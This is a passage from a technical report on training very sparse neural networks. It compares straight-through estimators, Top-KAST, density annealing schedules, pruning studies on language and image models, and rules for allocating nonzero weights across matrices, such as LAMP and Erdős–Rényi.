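They expect the flip rate in a healthy run to rise early, as different connections are tried, and then fall towards zero so that the surviving weights can settle. For a reference curve, they train a dense model and work out at each step which weights pruning would have kept, without removing any. The flip rate in plain straight-through training stayed above this reference, which they call "flip rate explosion".

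They trace part of it to near-ties, where two weights have almost equal magnitude but only one can be kept. Small updates keep swapping them, and each swap changes the network for every other weight.

One remedy is to shrink masked weights faster than active ones, so that a weight which has just lost its place doesn't stay at the edge of the threshold. *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch* (2021) introduced this as the sparse-refined straight-through estimator, or SR-STE. With plain gradient descent, the update is

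$$
w_t=w_{t-1}-\gamma\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}+\lambda_W\,(1-z)\odot w_{t-1}\right),
$$

where $\lambda_W$ sets the strength of the extra decay and $1-z$ restricts it to masked weights. Setting $\lambda_W=0$ gives the ordinary hidden copy. At $\gamma\lambda_W=1$, the decay cancels the whole stored value, and the masked weight starts again from zero, as in Gao and colleagues' design. SR-STE therefore covers the range between the two designs.

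In Hu and colleagues' experiments on a translation model, moderate decay gave better results than none or too much. They measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. The dense model scored 26.15, and straight-through training without decay scored 24.98. As they raised the decay strength $\lambda_W$, the score rose to 25.94, then fell to 25.62 at the strongest setting. The best value ranged from $10^{-6}$ for the translation model to $2\times10^{-3}$ for a small image transformer. To avoid a full training run for each candidate value, they measure the flip rate during warm-up and look for a value that brings it to between 60 and 95 percent of the dense model's rate.

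They also found that, with Adam, applying the decay directly to the weights didn't reduce the flip rate of BERT-base, a text model, but adding it to the gradient did. Adding it to the gradient brings back the uneven shrinkage that AdamW avoids, so masked weights with small gradients shrink fastest, which separates weights of nearly equal size. With $\epsilon=0.1$, though, Adam divides the decay by almost the same number for all weights with small gradients, so most of the benefit would probably disappear in a model trained with Gao and colleagues' settings.

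The flip rate needs rescaling for a model this sparse. At a density of 1 in 1,000, it can't exceed 0.2 percent, even if every active weight is replaced in one step. Dividing the number of changes by the number of active weights would make the measure easier to interpret, as would comparing it with a dense reference pruned to the same density.

### The jump at the threshold

Extra decay reduces the number of swaps, but each remaining swap still changes the network abruptly. *S-STE* (Hu, Zhu and Chen) argues that this discontinuity is the main weakness of straight-through training. Gradient descent relies on a small step having a small, predictable effect, and a step that changes the mask breaks that assumption.

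The smallest example has two weights, a budget of one nonzero weight and the loss $(w_1-w_2)^2$. The hidden weights start at 0.2 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.25. The mask keeps the first weight, so the model computes with 0.2 and 0, and the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4. Plain gradient descent moves the hidden weights to 0.1 and 0.2. The mask now keeps the second weight, and the next step returns both hidden weights to their starting values, so the cycle repeats forever and the loss stays at 0.04. Without the mask, the same learning rate reaches the minimum in one step.

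Resetting the masked weight to zero happens to fix this example. The first step then changes the weights from 0.2 and 0 to 0.1 and 0.1. Whichever weight the projection keeps, the loss falls to 0.01, and the surviving value halves again at every later step (by calculation). The reset design still has its own discontinuity, because a surviving weight that falls below the threshold jumps to zero.

The effect also appeared in a real language model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Hu and colleagues compared the loss after updating only the active values with the loss after also updating the mask. Updating only the values usually reduced the loss. Updating the mask as well often increased it, so keeping the old mask would have been better for that step. The gradient was also a much less accurate predictor of the actual change in loss than in dense training.

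Their replacement for the hard mask subtracts the third-largest magnitude in each group of four from the two largest and sets the other two to zero. For example, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.3, −0.1, 0, 0). When the second and third weights swap ranks, both are at zero, so nothing jumps. Since the subtraction makes all the surviving weights smaller, they multiply the result by

$$
\beta=\frac{w^\top S(w)}{\|S(w)\|^2},
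$$

where $S(w)$ is the matrix after subtraction. This is the factor that brings the sparse matrix closest to the dense one. They compute it only at the first step, because recomputing it made it grow and raised the flip rate. With the fixed factor, the flip rate followed the dense reference closely.

In a 4,000-step test on GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the loss was 3.395 for the dense model, 3.474 for SR-STE and 3.433 for the continuous function, so the continuous function closed about half the gap between SR-STE and the dense model. It did less well in longer runs on smaller models. At 124 million parameters its loss was 2.984, against 2.982 for SR-STE, and at 350 million it was 2.713 against 2.690. However, those runs also used lower-precision arithmetic and approximate gradients with the continuous function, which put it at a disadvantage. On an image transformer, its reported lead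 over SR-STE was 2.8 percentage points, but the SR-STE figure came from another paper. In the paper's own ablation, a plain hard mask scored 77.7 percent and the continuous one 78.8, so continuity itself probably adds closer to one point.

These experiments kept half the weights in the affected layers, 500 times the density of the sparsest transformers here. The same idea would extend to a whole matrix by subtracting the magnitude of the largest masked weight from the magnitude of every surviving weight. With only 1 in 1,000 weights kept, this would distort the surviving weights more if many of them are close to the threshold, and the 2:4 results don't show whether a smoother mask would be worth that distortion.

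### Training only a limited set of masked weights

Both the reset design and the hidden copy need a gradient for every entry, which is the one matrix product that sparse weights can't make cheaper. RigL, a prune-and-regrow method, reduces the cost by computing dense gradients only occasionally. Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues, in *Top-KAST*, avoid them altogether by dividing the weights of each layer into three sets according to stored magnitude:

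- $A$ contains the largest fraction $D$, and only these weights take part in the forward pass.
- $B$ contains the largest fraction $D+M$, so it includes $A$ and some masked weights. Only weights in $B$ receive gradients.
- $C$ contains the rest, whose stored values stay frozen.

A masked weight in $B$ accumulates updates, like a weight in a hidden copy, until it is large enough to enter $A$. A weight in $C$ can't grow, so it enters $B$ only if larger weights shrink below its frozen value. Without help this might never happen, and the first random selection would tend to persist.

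The method therefore adds an exploration loss, a penalty on the magnitudes of the weights in $B$. Weights in $C$ are not penalized, so the magnitudes of the others gradually shrink towards theirs. The penalty is $1/D$ times as strong for the masked part of $B$ as for $A$, where $D$ is the density. That is a factor of 10 at a density of 10 percent, and it would be a factor of 1,000 at a density of 1 in 1,000. As in SR-STE, the stronger decay keeps weights from staying near the threshold, and a masked weight needs a strong gradient to return.

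Jayakumar and colleagues tested how long this exploration has to last by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 90 percent of its weights masked. They gave all the masked weights gradients at first, then stopped them at different points in a 32,000-step run.

| Masked weights receive gradients for | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 steps | 68.26% |
| 5,000 steps | 72.05% |
| 16,000 steps | 74.14% |
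| All 32,000 steps | 74.65% |

Most of the benefit came in the first half. In another run, with 20 percent of the weights active and 50 percent receiving gradients, only about 5 percent of the weights that began in $C$ ever became active. Jayakumar and colleagues take this as a sign that training finds a good mask early and then refines it. But weights in $C$ receive no gradient from the loss, so the figure may be low partly because the method makes it hard for them to return.

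Which masked weights get gradients matters more as the model gets sparser. With 10 percent of the weights active and 20 percent trained, choosing the extra weights at random gave 74.76 percent accuracy, compared with 73.03 percent for choosing the largest. With 5 percent active and 10 percent trained, choosing the largest did better, with 70.42 percent compared with 68.48 percent for random choice. Random choice takes a long time to find the few useful connections among very many candidates.

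On enwik8, a benchmark for predicting text one character at a time, a dense transformer with 277 million parameters needed 0.99 bits per character, where lower is better. Top-KAST came close with far fewer active weights:

| Active weights | Weights receiving gradients | Active parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 55 million | 1.00 |
| 20% | 20% | 55 million | 1.02 |
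| 10% | 40% | 27.7 million | 1.03 |

In the middle row, masked weights received no gradient, so one could become active only if active weights shrank below it in magnitude. Giving every masked weight a gradient improved the result by only 0.02 bits. Sparsity hurt prediction more on WikiText-103, a word-level benchmark, where perplexity rose from 18.3 for the dense model to 32.2 with 5 percent of the weights active and 10 percent trained. Even that model was 50 times denser than one with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, so Top-KAST's success on enwik8 is weak evidence that a small exploration set would be enough at 1 in 1,000.

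### What the dense state costs

Gao and colleagues tried a related saving early in their project. They kept AdamW moments only for the $m\cdot L_0$ most important entries, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $m$ is a multiplier, and discarded the rest. They tried several values of $m$ and measures of importance, but training was noticeably worse at every reasonable $m$.

They don't identify the cause, but the re-entry condition may explain it. If a masked weight has lost its moments late in training and then receives a gradient $g$, its new first moment is only $0.1\,g$. When $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is far below $\epsilon$, the step is a tenth of what it would be with a full history of the same gradient, so the weight needs a gradient ten times as large to return. When $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is far above $\epsilon$, the step is about 0.45 times the learning rate whatever the gradient's size,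 and one noisy batch counts as much as a consistent signal. In both cases, the projection loses information that it uses to choose between masked weights.

The saving would have been large. The model described earlier has about 411 million weights, of which 411,000 are nonzero. At 32 bits per number, the memory works out as follows:

| What the program stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weight values, including zeros | 1.6 GB |
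| Gradients | 1.6 GB |
| Two AdamW moments | 3.3 GB |
| Total dense state | 6.6 GB |
| Moments for ten times the nonzero weights, with positions | 0.05 GB |
| All four numbers for the nonzero weights only, with positions | 0.008 GB |

A hidden copy needs no more memory than the reset design if the program stores the zeros explicitly, because the hidden values can be stored in their place. It would need more memory if the program stored only the nonzero weights. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest keeping all the weights in the computer's main memory and selecting the active ones there. They got comparable results when they updated the selection only every 100 steps, which reduces the amount of data sent to the graphics processor.

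Current hardware can handle 6.6 gigabytes, but the memory needed grows with the total number of weights, including the zeros. A model with 100 million nonzero weights at the same density would have 100 billion entries. Its weights, gradients and moments would need 1.6 terabytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for the nonzero entries alone (again by calculation). Gao and colleagues consider replacing AdamW with an optimizer that stores less state, such as plain stochastic gradient descent or signSGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient. They also suggest a hybrid that keeps full moments for a few entries and uses Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, for the rest. Another option they raise is to accept worse training if the memory saved allows a large enough model.

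## Lowering the density gradually

Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and gradually lower the limit on nonzero weights, a process called annealing. The usual argument for annealing is that weight magnitudes mean little early in training because the initial weights are random. Keeping only the largest 1 in 1,000 weights at the first step would therefore select positions at random. Any particular useful connection would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, and a path that needs two such connections in series would have a 1 in a million chance.

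Weight magnitudes become informative only as gradients move the weights, and when both weights on a two-weight path are zero, neither receives a gradient through that path. If the nonzero positions were random, 75 percent of such paths would have at least one nonzero weight at a density of 50 percent, compared with 19 percent at a density of 10 percent and 0.2 percent at a density of 1 in 1,000. Starting dense therefore lets gradients reach the weights on nearly all paths before the mask removes most of those paths.

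Pruning can also come too late, because once the learning rate has become very small, the remaining weights can no longer change enough to compensate for the ones removed. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, warn of the opposite problem, that pruning at a very high learning rate may remove weights before they have converged.

### Linear, cubic and geometric schedules

Let $u$ run from 0 to 1 over the annealing period and let $d_f$ be the target density. Three common schedules that start from a dense model are

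$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & d(u)=1-(1-d_f)\,u\\
\text{cubic:}\quad & d(u)=d_f+(1-d_f)(1-u)^3\\
\text{geometric:}\quad & d(u)=d_f^{\,u}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The linear schedule removes the same number of weights at every step. The cubic schedule comes from Zhu and Gupta, who reasoned that pruning can go fast while redundant connections are plentiful and should slow down as fewer remain. The geometric schedule removes the same fraction of the remaining weights at every step.

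For a target density of 0.001, the formulas give these values:

| | Linear | Cubic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at 50% of the annealing period | 50.05% | 12.59% | 3.16% |
| Density at 90% | 10.09% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Density at 99% | 1.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Share of the period spent below 1% density | 0.9% | 21% | 33% |
| Largest cut within one hundredth of the period | 91% of remaining weights | 15% | 7% |

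Almost all the difficulty of a linear schedule comes at the end. If annealing takes 50,000 steps, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix loses about 84 weights at every step. That is 84 out of 4.2 million at the first step, but 84 out of about 4,300, or 2 percent, at the last. In the last 500 steps the matrix goes from 46,100 nonzero weights to 4,194, an eleven-fold cut. The surviving weights have only those 500 steps to compensate for the removed ones, so this is where a linear run is most likely to break down. It is worth saving a checkpoint shortly before then.

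The cubic schedule makes its largest relative cuts about 87 percent of the way through, when the density is three times the target, but these are much smaller than the linear schedule's last cuts. The geometric schedule avoids dangerously large relative cuts near the end, but it removes half of all the weights in the first tenth of the period, when their magnitudes are least informative. The cubic schedule removes 27 percent in that time and the linear one 10 percent.

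Zhu and Gupta trained InceptionV3, an image classifier, on a cubic schedule until 87.5 percent of its weights were zero. At one point the schedule removed weights faster than the network could recover, and accuracy nearly collapsed. With further training, it rose again almost as quickly. This drop and recovery were more pronounced at higher sparsity. The sparse model reached 74.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.1 percent for the dense one.

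They also found almost no difference between updating the mask every 100 steps and every 1,000. This is unlikely to hold for a linear schedule that ends at a density of 1 in 1,000. With 50,000 annealing steps and an update every 1,000, the final update would take the density from 2.1 percent to 0.1 percent (again by calculation). Gao and colleagues avoid this jump by projecting after every step.

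### The 50 and 80 percent settings

Gao and colleagues use the linear schedule over the first 50 percent of training, but found it better to extend this to 80 percent for their largest and sparsest models. They also raise the learning rate as the density falls, and found no benefit from annealing without doing so.

Two features of this setup probably make up for the steep ending. The density is still about 50 percent a quarter of the way through the run, so the slow start has much the same effect as a separate dense phase. After the steepest cuts, the model also has half the run left to recover at its final density.

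If the annealing is extended to 80 percent of the run, density still falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent in about 0.72 percent of the run, up from 0.45 percent. The time left at the final density shrinks from 50 to 20 percent. A cubic schedule over the first half would spend about 10 percent of the run between those two densities and still leave the second half for recovery. That makes it an obvious candidate for very sparse models, though the case for it at this density is based on arithmetic and on experiments with much denser models.

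Lengthening the whole run gives the model more time to recover, but Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens generally made the circuits larger, even though it lowered the prediction loss.

### Fast schedules and a scheduling bug

Gao and colleagues say that annealing the density over a large part of training helps substantially, but in the same passage they report that schedules which drop rapidly over the first few training steps reached a similar final test loss. They don't give the shape of those schedules or the size of the difference. They mention only the loss for these schedules, so the circuits may have been worse.

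If the fast schedules are as good, the fact that early magnitudes are uninformative matters less for this method than it seems to. One possible reason is that a weight removed in the first few steps can still return. Another is that the model has learned almost nothing by then, so removing many weights at once does little damage.

A bug in Gao and colleagues' training is further evidence that the schedule doesn't need to be smooth. The weights inside the layers followed the intended schedule, but the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix and the biases went from dense to sparse over relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing the bug made the models very slightly worse in both prediction and interpretability, so Gao and colleagues kept it, and anyone who wants to reproduce their models needs to include it.

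The bug affected only a small part of the model. The embedding and unembedding matrices hold about 2 percent of the weights in the example model described earlier, so the result doesn't show that the same treatment would work for the MLP matrices. It may even be a reason to keep the embeddings dense for longer. While they are dense, every token can write to every channel of the residual stream, which might leave more options open as training determines which channels each layer reads. Gao and colleagues don't explain the result.

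Fast schedules, if they work, could save a lot of compute once training code skips the zeros. Today's code doesn't skip them, so a long annealing phase takes no extra compute. With code that did, most of the compute would go to the early, dense part of the run. The next table shows the average density over a whole run that ends at 1 in 1,000, calculated from the formulas above.

| Schedule | Average density over the run |
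|---|---|
| Linear over the first 80% | 40% |
| Linear over the first 50% | 25% |
| Cubic over the first 50% | 13% |
| Geometric over the first 50% | 7% |
| Linear over the first 1% | 0.6% |
| Sparse from the first step | 0.1% |

Even if a program exploited sparsity perfectly, the standard 50 percent annealing setting could save at most three quarters of the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues expect annealing to take a massive amount of compute if they scale up significantly.

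### Pruning during pretraining

The most systematic experiments on schedules come from researchers who want cheaper models and stop at far lower sparsity. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 language models and 112 image models, either dense or with 50, 75 or 87.5 percent of their weights removed. They used a cubic schedule that starts a quarter of the way through training and ends at three quarters. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

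$$
L=\left(a_S(1-S)^{b_S}+c_S\right)\left(\frac1N\right)^{b_N}+\left(\frac{a_D}{D}\right)^{b_D}+c .
$$

$S$ is the sparsity, $N$ is the number of nonzero weights and $D$ is the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants. Sparsity appears only in the first bracket, so it acts like a change in model size and doesn't alter the benefit of more data. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, adding zeros lowers the loss because there are more possible positions for them. Gao and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they made models larger without adding nonzero weights.

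But the gain levels off quickly. At 50 percent sparsity, a model performed like a dense one with 1.6 times as many nonzero weights. The factor rose to about 2.2 at 75 percent and 2.6 at 87.5 percent. When Frantar and colleagues kept only 1 weight in 64, the results were sometimes slightly worse than at lower sparsity, contrary to the formula. They suspect that imperfect pruning and optimisation caused this.

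Zhu and Gupta had found a similar limit in LSTMs, an older type of language model. They pruned a network of 66 million weights to 3.3 million and got a perplexity of 87.8. Pruning a network of 19.8 million weights to 3.0 million gave a better perplexity, 85.2. They advised starting with a dense model 5 to 10 times larger than the final one, not 20 times or more. Gao and colleagues use ratios as high as 1,000. Zhu and Gupta's limit may be partly due to their procedure, since they did not update masked weights and used the same training settings at every sparsity. They noted that more tuning might improve the sparsest models.

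In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) searched for the best times to start and stop pruning. They trained language models of 58 to 468 million parameters and removed 20 to 80 percent of the weights in the linear layers, leaving the embeddings dense. They pruned on a geometric schedule, removing a fixed fraction of the remaining weights every 100 steps. Across more than 80 combinations of schedule, sparsity and training length, starting pruning at 25 percent of the training compute and stopping at 75 percent gave the best or nearly the best loss.

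This rule doesn't carry over directly to a density of 1 in 1,000. Jin and colleagues count compute in proportion to the number of active weights, so a step after pruning counts as a fifth of a dense step at their highest sparsity, but would count as a thousandth at this density. The last quarter of the compute would then take 1,000 times as many steps as the first.

They also found that the final loss depends on the average number of active weights during training, $\bar N$, and not on the number left at the end:

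$$
L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .
$$

This is the usual scaling law for dense models with $\bar N$ in place of the fixed parameter count, and $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are again fitted constants. Jin and colleagues tested it by training four pairs of models, each with one sparse and one dense model that had the same average number of weights and trained on the same number of tokens. The two models in each pair ended with similar losses. The sudden rises in loss at each cut had little effect on the final loss, which supports the idea that a model can recover from a rough schedule given enough time.

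The law almost certainly breaks down long before the density reaches 1 in 1,000. A model with 411 million weights that follows Gao and colleagues' 50 percent setting has about 103 million active weights on average. By the formula, it should match a dense model with 103 million weights while taking four times the compute to train on the same data. Gao and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 1,000 times the compute. The law might fail because its derivation adds up the improvements in loss during training and ignores the increases caused by pruning. That is reasonable when at least a fifth of the weights remain, but 411,000 weights can't hold everything the model learned with 100 million, however long it was dense.

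### Pruning trained language models to 99 percent

A developer can also start from a fully trained dense model and prune it. Frantar and colleagues compared this with sparsifying from scratch on image models. Sparsifying from scratch needed 4.0 to 4.9 times as much data as pruning an existing model at 50 or 75 percent sparsity, but only 2.5 to 2.7 times as much at 87.5 percent. The researchers think pruning's advantage shrinks because the pruned model ends up further from its starting point. If so, a well-trained starting point would help even less at 99.9 percent. Once they counted the data used to train the dense model, sparsifying from scratch was at least four times more efficient.

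The chip company Cerebras published an early attempt of this kind in 2022. It trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, removed 20 to 33 percent of the remaining weights in its attention and MLP matrices, trained again, and repeated. The loss jumped at each cut and then recovered. With 83.8 percent of those weights removed, the model matched the dense one. But it had also seen much more data, and Frantar and colleagues show that the extra data alone could explain the result. Their formula, applied to a similar case, predicts a slightly lower loss for the longer-trained sparse model. Reaching a density of 1 in 1,000 with such cuts would take 18 to 31 rounds (by calculation).

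The more recent *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the schedule by comparing gradual pruning of LLaMA-2-7B with a single cut at the start, using the same score to rank the weights. Gradual pruning made 50 cuts on a cubic schedule over the first half of a 4,000-step run, then trained the remaining weights with a fixed mask. At 70 percent sparsity, the two methods' perplexities differed by only 0.01. At 90 percent, gradual pruning gave a perplexity of 11.6 and the single cut 14.1. At 99 percent, gradual pruning gave 19.7, which was 8.7 points lower than the single cut.

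This need not conflict with the success of Gao and colleagues' fast schedules, because a cut in the first steps of training destroys almost nothing and the mask can still change afterwards. A single cut to a trained model destroys much of what it has learned, and in Jang and colleagues' method the removed weights never return. The riskiest choice is therefore probably a steep cut late in training, as the linear schedule makes.

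Jang and colleagues also compared the linear and cubic schedules directly, on the small language model OPT-125M:

| Sparsity | Linear, perplexity | Cubic, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31.64 | 30.77 |
| 90% | 47.51 | 43.84 |

The cubic schedule raised the loss more at first but ended with a lower loss, and its advantage grew with sparsity. When a linear schedule reaches 90 percent sparsity in 50 cuts, the last cut removes only 15 percent of the remaining weights. If the target were to keep 1 in 1,000 weights, the last of 50 cuts would remove 95 percent. Both percentages are calculated. The case for the cubic schedule should therefore be stronger in a very sparse model, unless the much longer recovery in a full pretraining run evens out the difference.

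Spacing the cuts unevenly is another way to protect the end of the schedule. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes 32 cuts that follow the cubic formula, but progressively lengthens the training interval after each cut, from 8 steps to 248. The density falls faster early on, and the sparse model gets more time to adapt. With a target density of 1 in 1,000, density would be about 2 percent halfway through the run, compared with 13 percent for evenly spaced cuts. The paper reports that both the gradual path and the uneven spacing affect quality at extreme sparsity.

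Randrianantenaina and colleagues' LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 46.1 at 99 percent sparsity. Jang and colleagues reached 41.1 with evenly spaced cuts in density and about the same amount of text from the same dataset. But they updated all the surviving weights, while Randrianantenaina and colleagues updated only a small set at a time to save memory, so the comparison doesn't show which spacing is better.

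Even the best of these models was much worse than the dense LLaMA-2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.5. Jang and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B, which solved 88 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when dense, 28 percent at 70 percent sparsity and 2 percent at 99 percent. A 99 percent sparse model is still ten times as dense as the sparsest transformers in this report.

Both methods only remove weights. *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (2022) argues that standard schedules can't correct wrong removals, and proposes periodically raising the density so that wrongly pruned weights can recover. The benefit was largest at high sparsity. With top-k projection, raising the density might add little early in training, when pruned weights can return anyway. It could help more later, if high thresholds keep them from returning.

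## Deciding how many weights each matrix keeps

At a density of 1 in 1,000, the example model described earlier has about 411,000 nonzero weights to divide among 50 matrices. Gao and colleagues give every matrix the same density, so a matrix's share depends only on its size. The 16 MLP matrices get 65 percent of the nonzero weights, and the attention, embedding and unembedding matrices get the rest. (All figures for the example model in this section are calculations.)

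Equal density is a safe rule because it needs no information about the weights. Each matrix has its own threshold, so a matrix of small weights keeps the same fraction as a matrix of large ones. The drawback is that connections can't move to the matrices where they would reduce the loss most, although they can still concentrate within a matrix. In one model, Gao and colleagues traced a circuit that counts nested brackets, and its six channels had 283 edges between them.

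### One ranking for the whole model

The simplest alternative is to rank all 411 million weights together and keep the largest 411,000, whichever matrices they are in. This gives the sparse model closest to the dense one, so it never changes the weights more than a rule with fixed shares does. It also needs little communication when a model is spread over several processors. Jang and colleagues find the threshold by binary search, in which each processor counts the scores in its own part of the model and shares only the count.

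But matrices differ in scale for reasons unrelated to their importance. In the earlier example, scaling up the weights into a value channel and scaling down the weights out of it left the output unchanged. If we did this to every channel, a global ranking would shift much of the output matrix's budget to the value matrix.

Jang and colleagues measured the effect by pruning OPT-125M with three scores, including a first-order score that multiplies a weight by its average gradient and a second-order score that multiplies the squared weight by Adam's second moment. The table gives the perplexities.

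| Score | 70% sparse, ranked within layers | 70% sparse, ranked globally | 90% sparse, ranked within layers | 90% sparse, ranked globally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 32.44 | 34.54 | 47.62 | 54.79 |
| First-order | 36.61 | 36.49 | 56.32 | 54.30 |
| Second-order | 31.28 | 30.77 | 44.49 | 43.84 |

Global ranking made magnitude pruning worse but improved pruning with first- and second-order scores. A simple explanation is that rescaling changes a weight's magnitude but not the other two scores. If a weight grows tenfold and the weights after it shrink to compensate, its gradient shrinks tenfold, so both of those scores stay the same.

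Ranking all weights globally by magnitude nearly emptied the attention value and output matrices even at 70 percent sparsity, especially in the early layers, but left the query and key matrices fairly dense. This wastes the query and key weights, which still determine where each token attends, because the layer can copy almost nothing from there. In a plain feedforward network, an empty layer would cut the output off from the input. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the empty layer, so the model keeps working and the damage is easier to miss.

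A global threshold could do more lasting harm during sparse training. Under Gao and colleagues' reset rule, masked weights can't return once the threshold is well above the learning rate. If large weights elsewhere push the global threshold that high, a matrix that has lost its weights can regain them only through the minimum number of connections per neuron. The large $\epsilon$ further disadvantages matrices with small gradients.

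Some matrices can end up keeping fewer weights than others by accident. GPT-2's original code stores the query, key and value weights as one matrix of 2,048 by 6,144 entries. A projection applied to that stored matrix ranks all three together, so it could keep fewer value weights than query and key weights, even though the program nominally treats every matrix alike. Splitting the matrix before the projection avoids this.

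### Correcting for scale with LAMP and OWL

*Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* introduces a score, LAMP, that makes magnitudes comparable between matrices. It divides each squared weight by the sum of squares of all the weights in the same matrix that are at least as large:

$$
s_j=\frac{w_j^2}{\sum_{i:\,|w_i|\ge|w_j|}w_i^2}.
$$

A single global threshold on $s_j$ then determines how many weights each matrix keeps. Within a matrix, weights are still ranked by magnitude. The matrix's scale cancels in $s_j$, so multiplying a whole matrix by 10 doesn't change which weights are kept.

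For example, suppose two matrices can keep four weights in total. The first has weights 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with LAMP scores of 1, 0.45, 0.26 and 0.17. The second has weights 0.10, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, with scores of 1, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Rule | Kept in the first matrix | Kept in the second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Equal density | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.10, 0.02 |
| Global magnitude | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | None |
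| LAMP | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.10 |

LAMP keeps only one weight in the second matrix because that weight accounts for nearly all of the matrix's sum of squares. The largest weight in any matrix always scores 1, so every matrix keeps at least one weight, but a single weight is of little use in a matrix with 4.2 million entries.

The score comes from a bound on how much pruning one layer can change the output of a feedforward network. The bound is proportional to

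$$
\frac{\|W-\widetilde W\|_F}{\|W\|_F},
$$

where $\widetilde W$ is the pruned matrix and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The other factors are the same for every layer, so the relative change in a matrix determines the bound. LAMP applies this to one weight at a time, always removing the weight that causes the smallest relative change. The derivation assumes that each layer feeds only into the next. A transformer has attention and a residual stream, so for transformers the score is a heuristic.

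At extreme sparsity, LAMP also has a strong bias towards small matrices. The $j$-th largest weight in a matrix can score at most $1/j$, which it reaches when it and all the larger weights are equal in size. If the largest weights within each matrix are similar in size, all matrices would therefore keep about the same number of weights, regardless of how many entries they have. In the example model, each matrix would keep about 8,200 weights, making attention matrices four times as dense as MLP matrices. An average MLP neuron would have one incoming and one outgoing connection, compared with two of each under equal density.

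The main evidence for LAMP comes from image classifiers that were repeatedly pruned by 20 percent of their remaining weights and retrained. At a given sparsity, LAMP gave better accuracy than equal density, global magnitude or Erdős–Rényi allocation. Erdős–Rényi was the strongest alternative overall, but it did worse than global magnitude when the surviving weights were reset to earlier values after each cut. The best allocation therefore depends on how training continues after pruning, so these results are hard to apply to a mask that changes at every step.

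In 2024, Yin and colleagues proposed outlier-weighed layerwise sparsity (OWL) for trained language models. It multiplies each weight's magnitude by the typical size of its input activation and counts how many of the products in each layer are several times the layer's average. Layers with more of these outliers keep more weights, but every layer's density stays within a narrow range around the target.

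OWL's band of a few percentage points makes sense at 70 percent sparsity, but at 99.9 percent only 0.1 percent of the weights remain, so the band would have to be a ratio. OWL also relies on activation patterns that develop during training, so it offers little guidance in the first steps of a new run. Jang and colleagues count uneven allocation among several refinements that steadily but modestly improve one-shot pruning without preventing its collapse at extreme sparsity.

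### Erdős–Rényi allocation

A third approach looks only at the shapes of the matrices. Erdős–Rényi allocation takes its name from a model of random graphs and gives a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs the density

$$
d=c\,\frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}},
$$

with the constant $c$ chosen to meet the total budget. Multiplying by the number of entries leaves $c\,(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ nonzero weights. As *Rigging the Lottery* (2019), the paper that introduced RigL, explains, the number of connections then grows with the sum of the inputs and outputs, not with their product. Every matrix gets the same number of connections per input or output, so small matrices end up denser.

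For a model of width 2,048 with 8,192 MLP neurons, the fractions are

$$
\text{attention: }\frac{2048+2048}{2048\times2048}=\frac{1}{1024},\qquad
\text{MLP: }\frac{2048+8192}{2048\times8192}=\frac{1}{1638.4}.
$$

Attention matrices therefore get 1.6 times the density of MLP matrices. The next table compares this rule across the whole example model with equal density and with equal counts, which LAMP approaches when weights are similar in size. The vocabulary also has 2,048 tokens, so the embedding and unembedding matrices each get as many weights as an attention matrix.

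| Rule | Nonzero weights per attention matrix | Nonzero weights per MLP matrix | Incoming connections per MLP neuron | MLP share of all nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal density | 4,194 | 16,777 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Erdős–Rényi | 5,555 | 13,887 | 1.7 | 54% |
| Equal count | 8,221 | 8,221 | 1.0 | 32% |

Switching from equal density to Erdős–Rényi moves about 46,000 connections, 11 percent of the total, out of the MLPs. It moves none between early and late layers, because the matrices have the same shapes in every layer.

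Convolutional networks, the image models for which researchers developed much of this method, are less regular. Each layer applies small filters, called kernels, across an image, and later layers usually have many more channels. *Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) gives the version of the rule for $k\times k$ kernels, in which the density is proportional to

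$$
\frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}+2k}{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}\,k^2}.
$$

In ResNet-18, this formula gives an early layer with 64 input and 64 output channels about 8 times the density of a late layer with 512 of each. The first layer gets about 20 times the late layer's density. Equal density would leave the small early layers with few connections, even though all later layers depend on them.

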